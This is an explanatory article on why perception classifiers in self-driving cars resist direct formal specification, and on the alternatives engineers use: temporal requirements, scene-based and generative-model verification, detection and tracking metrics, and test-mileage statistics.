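# Formal verification of perception components: why classifiers resist direct specification, and what can be required instead

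## What a perception component does and what formal verification asks of it

A perception component is the software in a self-driving car, drone or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the objects around the machine. Other software plans the machine's movements from that description, so a car will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it. In formal verification, engineers state mathematically what a system must do, then use algorithms to prove that it does so or to find a case where it fails. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone controllers. Perception is much harder to verify, mainly because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image. Engineers have instead looked for requirements they can write down, such as that an object must not drop out of the description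 without a reason.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

A self-driving car's sensors deliver a new set of measurements, called a frame, many times a second. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each kind of sensor contributes on the company's driverless taxis. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add details that shape doesn't reveal, such as the text on a street sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures how fast things move and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

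After some cleaning of the raw data, a detector (nearly always a neural network) draws a bounding box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around the same object, so a later step keeps only the box with the highest score in each overlapping group. A classifier then assigns a class such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, though many networks find and classify objects in one pass. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four possible errors: the network misses an object, reports one that is not there, assigns the wrong class, or gets the size wrong.

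Up to this point, the software may have processed each frame separately. The tracker compares new detections with earlier ones, decides which belong to the same physical object, and gives each object a lasting identifier. A track is the tracker's record of one object over time, including its positions and estimated velocity. A prediction module extends the tracks a few seconds into the future, and the planner picks a path that stays clear of them.

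The table shows three frames of output for one road user. It is adapted from an example in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022), which uses a recording from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The times, the classes and the score of 0.57 come from that example. The other two scores and the boxes are placeholders.

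| Frame | Time (s) | Identifier | Class | Confidence | Box (left, top, right, bottom, in pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2 | cyclist | 0.61 | 208, 165, 246, 270 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 | cyclist | 0.57 | 210, 165, 249, 271 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | pedestrian | 0.55 | 213, 164, 252, 272 |

Within 80 milliseconds the cyclist has become a pedestrian. That matters downstream, because a prediction module expects cyclists and pedestrians to move differently.

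Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024) note in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* that an object's identifier may be unique across a whole recording or only within a single frame. In their sample data, number 2 belongs to a yellow bus in one frame and to a child in the next. Anyone who writes a requirement about "object 2" first has to find out which convention the data follow, or a correct output will look like a single object changing class.

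In current vehicles, the separate stages of this pipeline have partly merged. Waymo reports that the early approach, with separate modules for pedestrians, car tracking and traffic lights, became unmaintainable, and that it moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a second that predicts other road users and proposes trajectories. The first network still produces an explicit list of objects, partly so that Waymo can check outputs while the car is driving. But it also passes on embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers without an assigned meaning. A requirement on the object list therefore constrains only part of what the planning stage receives.

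### The three ingredients of a verification problem

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to a verification tool: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ the system must have. The tool outputs yes or no. If the output is no, the tool usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools support a yes with a proof that other software can check. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, write the question as S ∥ E ⊨ φ, read as "S, running together with E, satisfies φ".

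All three are difficult for a self-driving car. The system contains a network with a huge number of learned parameters, which no one designed individually. Verification engineers normally let the modelled environment do anything within stated constraints, including things the real one would never do. This is safe because a proof that covers too many behaviours also covers the real ones. But Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic, and they expect a permissive model to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. They also ask what the specification Φ would even be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead.

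### What proof, monitoring and testing can each establish

A proof covers every behaviour of the model, including the infinitely many that nobody will test, but it doesn't by itself cover the real machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real machine in a real place. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one if the assumptions connecting them are true of the machine and its surroundings. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the machine.

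A monitor is a program that reads the actual sequence of outputs and reports whether it violated a formal requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example that a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. The track in the table breaks the second part of this requirement, and the monitor can report the violation without any information about whether the object was really a cyclist. This is a large advantage because, as Cheng and colleagues stress, a car on the road has no ground truth (correct labels) to compare its output with.

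A monitor can establish facts only about the run it has observed, and its results arrive late. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and processing ten frames a second covers 1.5 metres per frame. If the monitor needs five frames to notice a missing object, the car loses 7.5 metres of braking distance.

Testing means running the component on chosen inputs and checking the results. A single failure shows that the component can fail. Passing on many well-chosen inputs raises confidence, but each pass shows very little about any other input. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that testing alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe, because it would take an unrealistic number of miles and even a slight change to the software would mean starting the count again.

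Seshia and colleagues also use the term "formal verification" for simulation-based searches for violations of a formal requirement, even when finding no violation proves nothing. A supplier's claim to have "formally verified" a component may therefore mean that it proved the component meets a requirement, or only that it searched for violations and found none.

### A proof that a car stops at a stop sign

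Fulton and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple car. It is at position x on a straight road, moving at speed v, and the stop sign is at position m. The car can accelerate at up to A and brake at up to b. Its controller can choose a new acceleration a at any time, and does so at least once every ε seconds. A clock t measures the time since the last choice.

By the theorem, if the car starts with enough room to brake before the sign, it never goes past the sign (x ≤ m), no matter how many choices the controller makes or how much time passes. "Enough room" means v² ≤ 2b(m − x), since a car that brakes at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop.

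The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The condition above follows from the worst case. If the car accelerates now, it may keep accelerating for the full ε seconds before the controller can act again. By then it will have covered εv + Aε²/2 metres and will be travelling at v + Aε. That distance plus the distance needed to brake from the higher speed must fit into m − x, and multiplying this inequality by 2b gives the condition.

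Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², and can choose again every tenth of a second. It needs 18.75 metres to stop. It may accelerate only if the sign is at least 21.02 metres away, because the extra 2.27 metres allow for the worst case, in which it accelerates for a full tenth of a second before braking.

In this example, the controller's rule is the system, the equations of motion are the environment, and x ≤ m is the property. Engineers can state the formula in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and have it check every step of the proof.

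### The assumption that the state of the world is known

The weak point is m, which the formula treats as a number the controller already has. No sensor on a real car supplies it. The perception component has to find the sign in the image, recognise it as a stop sign and estimate its distance, and the proof covers none of these steps.

With the same made-up figures, errors in the perception component can cause failures even though the mathematics is correct. If the component consistently places the sign three metres too far away, the controller stops the car before a point three metres beyond the sign. If it first reports the sign at a distance of 15 metres, the car no longer has the 18.75 metres it needs, so the theorem's starting condition is false and the theorem does not apply. If the sign drops out of the object list for half a second, the controller has no m to put into its rule.

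Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions of verification that break down in real autonomous systems. The first is that a symbolic description of the world is available, at least to within some error bound. The other two are that the designer has a complete model of how every agent makes decisions and an accurate model of how actions change positions and speeds. In their attempt to remedy the first problem, they located objects in the frames of an Atari game by comparing image patches with stored templates, then enforced safety rules on the resulting positions. They concede that this does not show how to make the template matching itself reliable. Most of the properties they would like to see verified are requirements over time, and object permanence is first on their list.

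Researchers often leave perception out of their assumptions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the labels they attached concerned sensing or perception, against 53.8 per cent for modelling. Some of the systems in those papers presumably have no camera, so the low share alone is weak evidence of neglect. Stronger evidence is that sensing assumptions were rare even where the guarantee depends directly on measurement quality. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), most formal approaches that do model vision reduce it to simple error probabilities and noise parameters.

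Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, still describe the camera-based case as largely open. Their main experiment is close to the stop-sign problem: a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. Here, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and a second network sets the brakes. Since no formula describes a camera, they train a small generative network to produce the image the camera would see at each distance and speed, under a range of conditions such as different lighting. They then verify the closed loop of image generator, perception network, controller and car.

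They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an earlier greyscale image generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 GPU-hours. With their own colour generator, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498 after 550 GPU-hours. The other 1,825 were unresolved, and nearly all of them had not yet been analysed.

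The crash cells should not count heavily against the perception network. A rough calculation with the paper's braking constants shows that the car would crash in about three tenths of the grid even if it braked fully from the first instant.

Two other features of the experiment are more worrying. The most accurate perception network, with an average error of 0.17 metres, was by far the hardest to verify. Verification covered ten cells in about ten GPU-hours, against 120 cells for a simpler network with more than twice the error. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the component that performs better and the one that is easier to verify. The guarantee also holds only for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and evaluated their colour generator on simulated frames, and they acknowledge that no formal result ties it to a real camera. The experiment replaces the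 assumption that m is known with the assumption that the image generator is faithful. This is progress, because engineers can at least check the generator against recorded images.

### The order of the work

An engineer who has to specify and check a perception component starts with what must hold on the road, for instance that the car does not pass the stop sign. The engineer then chooses requirements on the component that someone can write down, such as a bound on the distance error or a rule that a reported sign stays reported until the car has passed it. Each requirement needs a proof if a usable model of the component exists, and otherwise a monitor that reads the component's output. The engineer then tries to break the requirement with the worst weather, occlusions and lighting they can find or simulate. Finally, the engineer determines which claims hold for the real component and which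 hold only for a model of it, and who has checked the assumptions that link the two.

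## Why a classifier has no direct specification

An engineer who wants to close the gap in the stop-sign proof might try to prove that the perception component itself is correct. For a classifier, this would take a direct specification, meaning a statement of which output is correct for each input image. For pedestrians it would look like this:

for every image x, if Pedestrian(x) then f(x) = pedestrian.

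Here f is the classifier, and x is the list of numbers that make up the image, three per pixel for a colour camera. A verification tool can work with f because a trained network is a very long formula. It can't work with Pedestrian(x) until someone writes that as a formula over the same numbers, which nobody knows how to do.

### The circularity argument

Suppose someone found the formula, which would take in pixel values and return "true" for exactly the images that show a pedestrian. A computer could evaluate it on every camera frame, so it would itself be a perfect pedestrian classifier, and the manufacturer would install it in the car instead of f. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

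An imperfect formula does not solve the problem. If it omits people in wheelchairs, a network that also fails to recognize them will pass verification, and the proof will be mathematically valid.

A sorting routine's output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. Both conditions are easy to check, and neither explains how to sort. A classifier differs because it chooses from a short list of classes, so anyone who can check an answer can also find it by trying "pedestrian", "cyclist", "car" and so on until the check succeeds. Sorting a list of 20 numbers this way could mean trying about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

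The lack of a direct specification comes from the perception task, not from the use of a neural network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) note in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that the usual program specifications apply to a network that sorts. A hand-written pedestrian detector, however, would have no direct specification. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe proofs of safety properties for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but that network receives the other aircraft's position as an input and does no perception.

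The circularity argument proves a little less than it seems to. A classifier that is too slow to install in a car can still be a useful specification for a faster one. For example, the definition of a prime number amounts to a slow test (try dividing by every smaller number above 1), and programmers can prove fast tests correct against it. A perfect pedestrian recogniser that took a week per image would likewise make an excellent specification. The obstacle is that nobody has a recogniser, at any speed, that they would trust as a definition. A definition might also work in some direction other than from image to answer, and several of the attempts below depend on this.

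### Pixels, possible images and blurred classes

Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that there is no exact characterisation of what a pedestrian "is or looks like". Defining what a pedestrian is and describing what one looks like are separate difficulties, and specifying which images can occur at all is a third.

A pedestrian's appearance in pixels depends on clothing, posture, distance, weather, light and camera angle. A person in a dark coat at night and a person in a white shirt at noon may not share a single pixel value. Any handwritten rule would have to cover every combination of these factors, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect it would be very tedious to build and still incomplete.

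Even requirements that don't mention pedestrians raise the question of which images can occur. Any grid of numbers is technically an image. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and nearly all of them are noise. A verification tool allowed to search them all will find violations among the noise. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that allowing every pixel value always produced counterexamples of this sort, such as images without any texture, which experts then rejected. Excluding such images in advance would require defining "looks like a real road" over pixels, which is no easier than defining "shows a pedestrian". *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established method for modelling the range of real images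 a system might encounter.

The word "pedestrian" is also ambiguous. A person pushing a bicycle might be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and complete knowledge of the scene wouldn't settle it. This is probably the easiest difficulty to live with. A standards committee can decide that anyone with both feet on the ground is a pedestrian, or a requirement can accept either label, although neither convention yields a formula over pixels. New borderline cases will arise, such as a child pushing a scooter along with one foot, but the car has to avoid hitting the child in any case.

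### Which properties engineers can specify

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues suggested that engineers specify the whole vehicle instead of its learned components. They called formal specifications for such components hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test. For testing a component, they would accept a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of behaviour. These are expert judgements, and neither the 2016 paper nor the 2018 one proves that formal specification is impossible.

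In the 2018 paper, Seshia, Desai and colleagues classified the properties that researchers had specified for neural networks. The table gives the classes most relevant to perception. The last column reflects the distinction in formal methods between properties that a single run of the system can violate and hyperproperties, whose violations can be found only by comparing several runs.

| Class of property | Example | Runs needed to show a violation |
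|---|---|---|
| System-level | The moving car always keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | Usually one |
| Input-output relation | If the input lies in region P, the output lies in region Q | One |
| Robustness around one image | Small changes to this image do not change the class | One |
| Robustness everywhere | Any two similar images get similar outputs | Two |
| Semantic invariance | Moving or resizing a car in the image does not change the answer "car" | Two |
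| Temporal | A network with memory produces its outputs in a permitted order | One |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from the same distribution as the training data | Many |

Only an input-output relation could express a direct specification, and the published examples cited for such relations restrict the input condition P and the output condition Q to simple forms such as geometric regions. Robustness and invariance do not depend on what the image shows, so a network that answers "no car" to every image satisfies both perfectly.

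Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggested comparing scenes instead of pixels, to get more meaningful properties. If s and s′ describe similar scenes, and R is the process that renders a scene as an image, then the classifier's outputs f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) should be similar. They considered this work very preliminary. Other researchers have since used the same step from scene to image to define which outputs are correct, as well as which should be similar.

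### Learning the missing definition

If nobody can write a definition, a network might be able to learn one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a network developed by Audi, which runs as a standby for the main system. It reads camera images and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. "Steering to the far left" is a simple condition on the output numbers, but "the road bends to the right" is a condition on the image, which raises all the difficulties described above.

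They therefore trained a small second network, called an input property characterizer, on images labeled for whether the road bends right. The characterizer takes as input the neuron values in one of the last layers of the Audi network, not the image itself. The verification tool then searches for any combination of values in that layer for which the characterizer outputs "bends right" and the Audi network outputs "far left". If there is none, no image can cause the error, because every image produces some combination of values in that layer. The tool can therefore ignore all the earlier layers and the huge number of pixels.

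Allowing every combination of neuron values would be far too permissive, so the researchers allowed only the range observed on the training images, which came from one segment of the German A9 motorway. If one neuron's value had varied between −0.1 and 0.6, for instance, the proof covers only that interval, and a monitor in the car must warn when the value leaves it. These ranges alone were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

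Under these conditions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason. For some other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characterizer did barely better than chance. They attributed this to the network discarding the information before the last layers, since it wasn't needed to compute the waypoint.

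The proof assumes that the characterizer is right about every possible image. But the characterizer is also a classifier, so it has no direct specification either. If it can be wrong, Cheng, Huang and colleagues weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the property and the characterizer misses it. When the property is rare, 1 − γ can be high even for a bad characterizer. If one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian, a characterizer that never recognises one still has a γ of only 0.001, so the guarantee is 99.9 per cent even though the proof covers no images with pedestrians.

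Both networks can also fail together. If the early layers encode a right-hand bend as a straight road, the characterizer receives only that encoding and may output "no bend". The proof then leaves out an image that it should have covered. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recommends training such a "specification network" on different data from the network under test, to avoid systematic errors, and suggests that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply these networks. A separate reference network could be larger and better tested than the one in the car, but the proof would still establish only that the two networks agree.

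### Starting from the scene

A graphics program starts with a list of objects, their positions and a camera, and computes the pixels. This is much easier than perception, which has to go from the pixels back to the objects. It also allows a different kind of definition, in which an image shows a pedestrian if some scene containing a pedestrian produces that image. Using this definition as a classifier would mean searching through every possible scene, but a proof can start from the scenes, where the engineer already knows the right answer.

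*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) defines correctness in this way, relative to a set of world states and an "observation process" that turns them into inputs. Its algorithm, Tiler, divides the states into small tiles. For each tile, it computes bounds on the images the camera could take and compares the network's possible outputs with the range of correct answers.

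Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a whole driving simulator as the observation process. They write the requirement as

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, p(g(s))),

where S is the set of scene descriptions, g is the simulator, p is the perception component, and Φ is the property. Φ might state that p recovers the number and positions of the pedestrians in s to within some tolerance. This deals with all the difficulties at once, at least on paper. The possible images are those that g can generate, and a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as one.

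Their experiment is much smaller than this ambition. The images are black-and-white grids of up to 7 by 7 pixels, an obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network must raise an alert if there is one in the bottom half. The fastest solver took 0.04 seconds to prove that the network never misses an obstacle on a 3-by-3 grid and 434 seconds on a 7-by-7 grid, where three other solvers failed to finish within an hour. The experiment also illustrates the circularity argument, because the specification, "at least one pixel in the bottom half is white", is a one-line program that does the network's job perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that obstacles have a formal definition in this toy problem, and they leave the formal description of a realistic simulator to future work.

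#### A camera model

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) handles larger scenes by using a simpler image process. The scenes consist of coloured triangles, and a pinhole camera model computes what a vehicle sees from each position. To cover every position in a small region at once, the method computes an "interval image", which stores a range of colours for each pixel. If a pixel is pure red from some positions and white from others, the interval image stores 255 for its red value and the range 0 to 255 for its green and blue values. When one triangle is certain to hide another at some pixel, the algorithm leaves out the hidden triangle's colours. The paper proves that the interval image contains every image the camera could take from the region.

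A neural-network verifier then finds all the directions (left, straight or right) that the vehicle's network might choose for any image within those ranges. The algorithm moves the region in each direction and repeats these steps until the vehicle has reached its target or might have hit something. A possible collision may arise only because the colour ranges are wide, so the algorithm divides the region into smaller pieces and checks again. The algorithm represents an obstacle as a triangle in the scene, so no one has to define an obstacle in pixels.

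Habeeb and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that follows a road and a simulated warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. Of 33 runs, the tool proved 21 safe, found a real collision in seven, and left five unresolved after 20 hours. In a scene with 68,400 edges, made from a map of London, the tool took about 82 hours to prove a 10.5-metre flight safe.

These results are exact for the virtual world. Applying them to a real vehicle requires trusting the 3D model and the camera model, which omits weather, motion blur and sensor noise. The results also assume that the scene is static and the camera always faces the same way. Habeeb and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most of the unsafe behaviours found in simulation also occurred on a real track, and most of the safe ones stayed safe. These studies are decent evidence for using simulation, but they fall well short of proving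 that behaviour that is safe in simulation will be safe in reality.

#### A generative model

There is no ready-made list of triangles for real runways and roads, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to produce the images. Their example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres a second and steers using a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. It produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing tools can verify. Akinwande and colleagues later used the same construction for their braking car.

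Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so a poor generator can make the proof easier. The researchers rejected one generator because it produced only views of the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so the proof would have left out every view with a dash in it. After their first verification results, they also noticed that the chosen generator often drew faulty images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was a sensible repair, but it relied on people judging which pictures resembled a runway, and nobody can formalise that judgement.

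Katz and colleagues measured what the generator leaves out by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Even when this distance is small, the proof doesn't extend to the training image, because a small change in the pixels may change the network's answer. Proving the controller safe for every image within that distance of a generated one would close this gap, and they mention combining their method with noise as future work. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. They also left other weather and times of day for future work.

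### The objection that every requirement starts out informal

One might object that this holds perception to an unfair standard, since every formal requirement starts as an informal intention. Nobody has proved that x ≤ m captures what a traffic law means by stopping at a stop sign. Seshia and colleagues themselves note that good specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded. A specification also need not be complete.

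Every formal specification starts from an informal intention, but some are much easier to check against that intention than others. Anyone can read x ≤ m, or the two conditions for sorting, and judge whether the formula matches what was intended. Nobody can do that with the weights of a specification network or an image generator, so people can only look at samples of its behavior, as Katz and colleagues did. A scene made of triangles is somewhere in between, since an engineer can inspect the model and notice that it leaves out rain. The difference between perception and sorting is therefore one of degree, but it is large enough to change how much assurance a proof gives.

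The point about completeness is much stronger. Engineers can write requirements that need no definition of a pedestrian, and can check many of them on real output, but they can't combine these into a guarantee that the component detects every pedestrian. For example, a rule that a pedestrian, once reported, must stay reported will expose a tracker that loses people, but it won't catch a detector that never reports a pedestrian in the first place. Still, a proof that the Audi network never steers far left on a right-hand bend would be worth having even if it left many other errors possible.

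## What comparison with labelled data can and cannot establish

People can state the correct output for one image at a time, but not for every possible image. In each recorded frame, annotators draw a box around every pedestrian, cyclist and car, and give each box a class and, in video, an identifier. These labels, called the ground truth, serve as a direct specification for the recorded frames only. Engineers run the perception component on the same frames, compare its output with the labels and compute a few standard scores.

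### From overlapping boxes to a score

A detector's box almost never matches the label to the pixel, so the scoring program needs a rule for when the two count as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a label runs from 200 to 240 pixels across and from 160 to 260 pixels down, an area of 40 × 100 = 4,000. The detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300, so the IoU is 0.51.

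At the common threshold of 0.5, this detection counts as correct. One more pixel of error in each direction would lower the IoU to 0.48, and the program would then record two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection in nearly the same place.

The program pairs each label with at most one detection. A pair is a true positive (TP), a label without a partner is a false negative (FN), and a detection without a partner is a false positive (FP). Two ratios follow:

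precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of reported objects that appear in the labels, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector reported. Both depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision summarises the whole range of confidence thresholds in one number. If there are four labelled pedestrians, for example, a detector might report five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting the top two boxes gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Accepting the top four gives 0.75 for both. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, so precision counts as 0 for the last quarter of recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of the best precision available at each level of recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69. The mean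 over all classes is mean average precision (mAP), the main figure reported in most detection papers.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose two detectors each find a pedestrian in 950 of 1,000 frames, at 25 frames a second, with no false detections. Both have a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 1, but one misses 50 scattered frames and the other misses 50 in a row. The scattered misses last 0.04 seconds each, and a tracker can normally bridge them. The unbroken gap lasts 2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres, more than the 33 metres it needs to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

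Tracking scores might be expected to separate the two, since they deal with objects over time. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines the three main ones.

- MOTA adds up the false negatives, the false positives and the identity switches (places where an object's identifier changes), divides by the number of labelled boxes and subtracts the result from 1.
- IDF1 pairs each labelled track with at most one reported track. A detection counts as correct only if it belongs to the paired track, and the score is IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP), where the "ID" marks true and false detections under this stricter rule.
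- HOTA is the geometric mean of a detection score, TP / (TP + FN + FP), and an association score. For each correct detection, the association score takes all the boxes in the labelled track or the reported track and asks in what share of them the two coincide. It then averages these shares. The final HOTA figure is itself an average over 19 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

Luiten and colleagues argue that MOTA puts too much weight on detection and IDF1 too much on association. The 2025 survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* describes HOTA as often the main measure in tracker benchmarks. The table applies all three formulas to the made-up pedestrian, assuming that every box the detector draws fits perfectly.

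| Frames missed | Identifier after the gap | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered | Same | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| The first 50 | No earlier track | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| 50 in a row, halfway through | Same | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| 50 in a row, halfway through | New | 0.949 | 0.487 | 0.672 |
| 50 in a row, after frame 900 | New | 0.949 | 0.923 | 0.901 |

During a two-second gap in detection, the car travels 40 metres without detecting the object, whichever identifier the tracker assigns afterwards. If the tracker resumes the old identifier, every score is the same as if the missed frames had been scattered. If it assigns a new one, IDF1 and HOTA fall, but how far depends on where the gap lies in the recording.

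The second row is arguably the worst for a driver, because the pedestrian has stepped into view and the car has not yet detected them. *CaTDet* (2018), a paper on detecting objects in video, points out that an object's first detection matters most because it determines the response time. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) tested how much mAP changes when detections come late. They took a detector's output on 120 video clips and deleted the first five detections of every object. The mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their own measure, average delay, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. They also found a similar mismatch in a real detector that saved computation by fully analysing only every tenth frame. It had a much better mAP than an undertrained frame-by-frame detector (0.613 against 0.567) but was slightly slower to pick up new objects.

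A delay measure catches one kind of failure that averages miss, and an engineer could add another measure for the longest gap. Both are easy to compute from labelled video, but someone has to think of each failure before it can be measured, and a table of averages doesn't show which failures it leaves out.

### How many clean frames a low failure rate takes

Suppose the engineer has defined what counts as a failure, and the component processes all n frames of the test set without one. If the frames are independent, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A component that fails on a fraction p of frames has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of processing n frames without a failure. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

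Showing that a component fails on fewer than one frame in 100 million requires 300 million frames without a failure, or about 3,300 hours of video at 25 frames a second. That target is modest, since it still allows a failure every 1,100 hours of driving.

Public datasets are much smaller than this. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and is labelled twice a second, which gives about 40,000 labelled frames in total. Making no errors on these frames would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 13,000 frames, or one failure every nine minutes at 25 frames a second.

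Labelling more frames is slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), annotators spent an average of 44 seconds on each box they drew. At that rate, drawing a box around one pedestrian in each of 300 million frames would take about 1,800 working years. Software can reduce this time by carrying a box from one frame to the next, but then the reference answers come partly from another tracker.

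#### Why the bound is optimistic

The formula treats each frame as an independent trial, but two frames taken 40 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. Suppose each pedestrian stays in view for 250 frames and the detector finds that person in either all of them or none. Then 300 million frames contain only 1.2 million independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate becomes 1 in 400,000, which is 250 times weaker.

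Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Mao and colleagues compared one detector's delays with those expected if it had the same chance of finding every object in every frame. Most delays fitted fairly well, but there were far more very long ones than expected. The researchers attribute these to "hard instances" that the detector keeps missing, and these are the misses that should worry a driver. The frames also have to resemble the ones the car will meet, because a thousand hours of footage from one sunny city give little evidence of how the detector will perform in sleet.

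After a software change, earlier test results may no longer apply, as Fulton and colleagues warned about certification from test miles. Recorded frames have one advantage over test miles, because engineers can replay them through the new version overnight. But if they wrote the new version to fix failures on those frames, a replay without errors shows that the fixes worked but gives little evidence about unseen frames. A new camera also makes the old recordings less relevant.

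#### The same arithmetic on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to road miles. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe events are more common, so they need far less driving. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse than the human injury rate.

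Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety before release. The required mileage is now achievable, since Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 million miles by 2026. However, they covered those miles in public service and with changing software, so the total doesn't show that test driving can prove a car safe before it carries passengers. It also doesn't isolate the perception component, whose mistakes may do no harm for years because the planner was cautious or the pedestrian jumped back.

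*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, replies that developers already have some confidence before the first mile because they have taken many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the miles add to it. Suppose the failure rate is either one per 100 million miles or one per million. After a million miles without a failure, an engineer who was 90 per cent sure of the lower rate will be 96 per cent sure, while one who started at 50 per cent will reach only 73. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. For a perception component, that confidence has to come from something other than the test.

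### Errors in the labels

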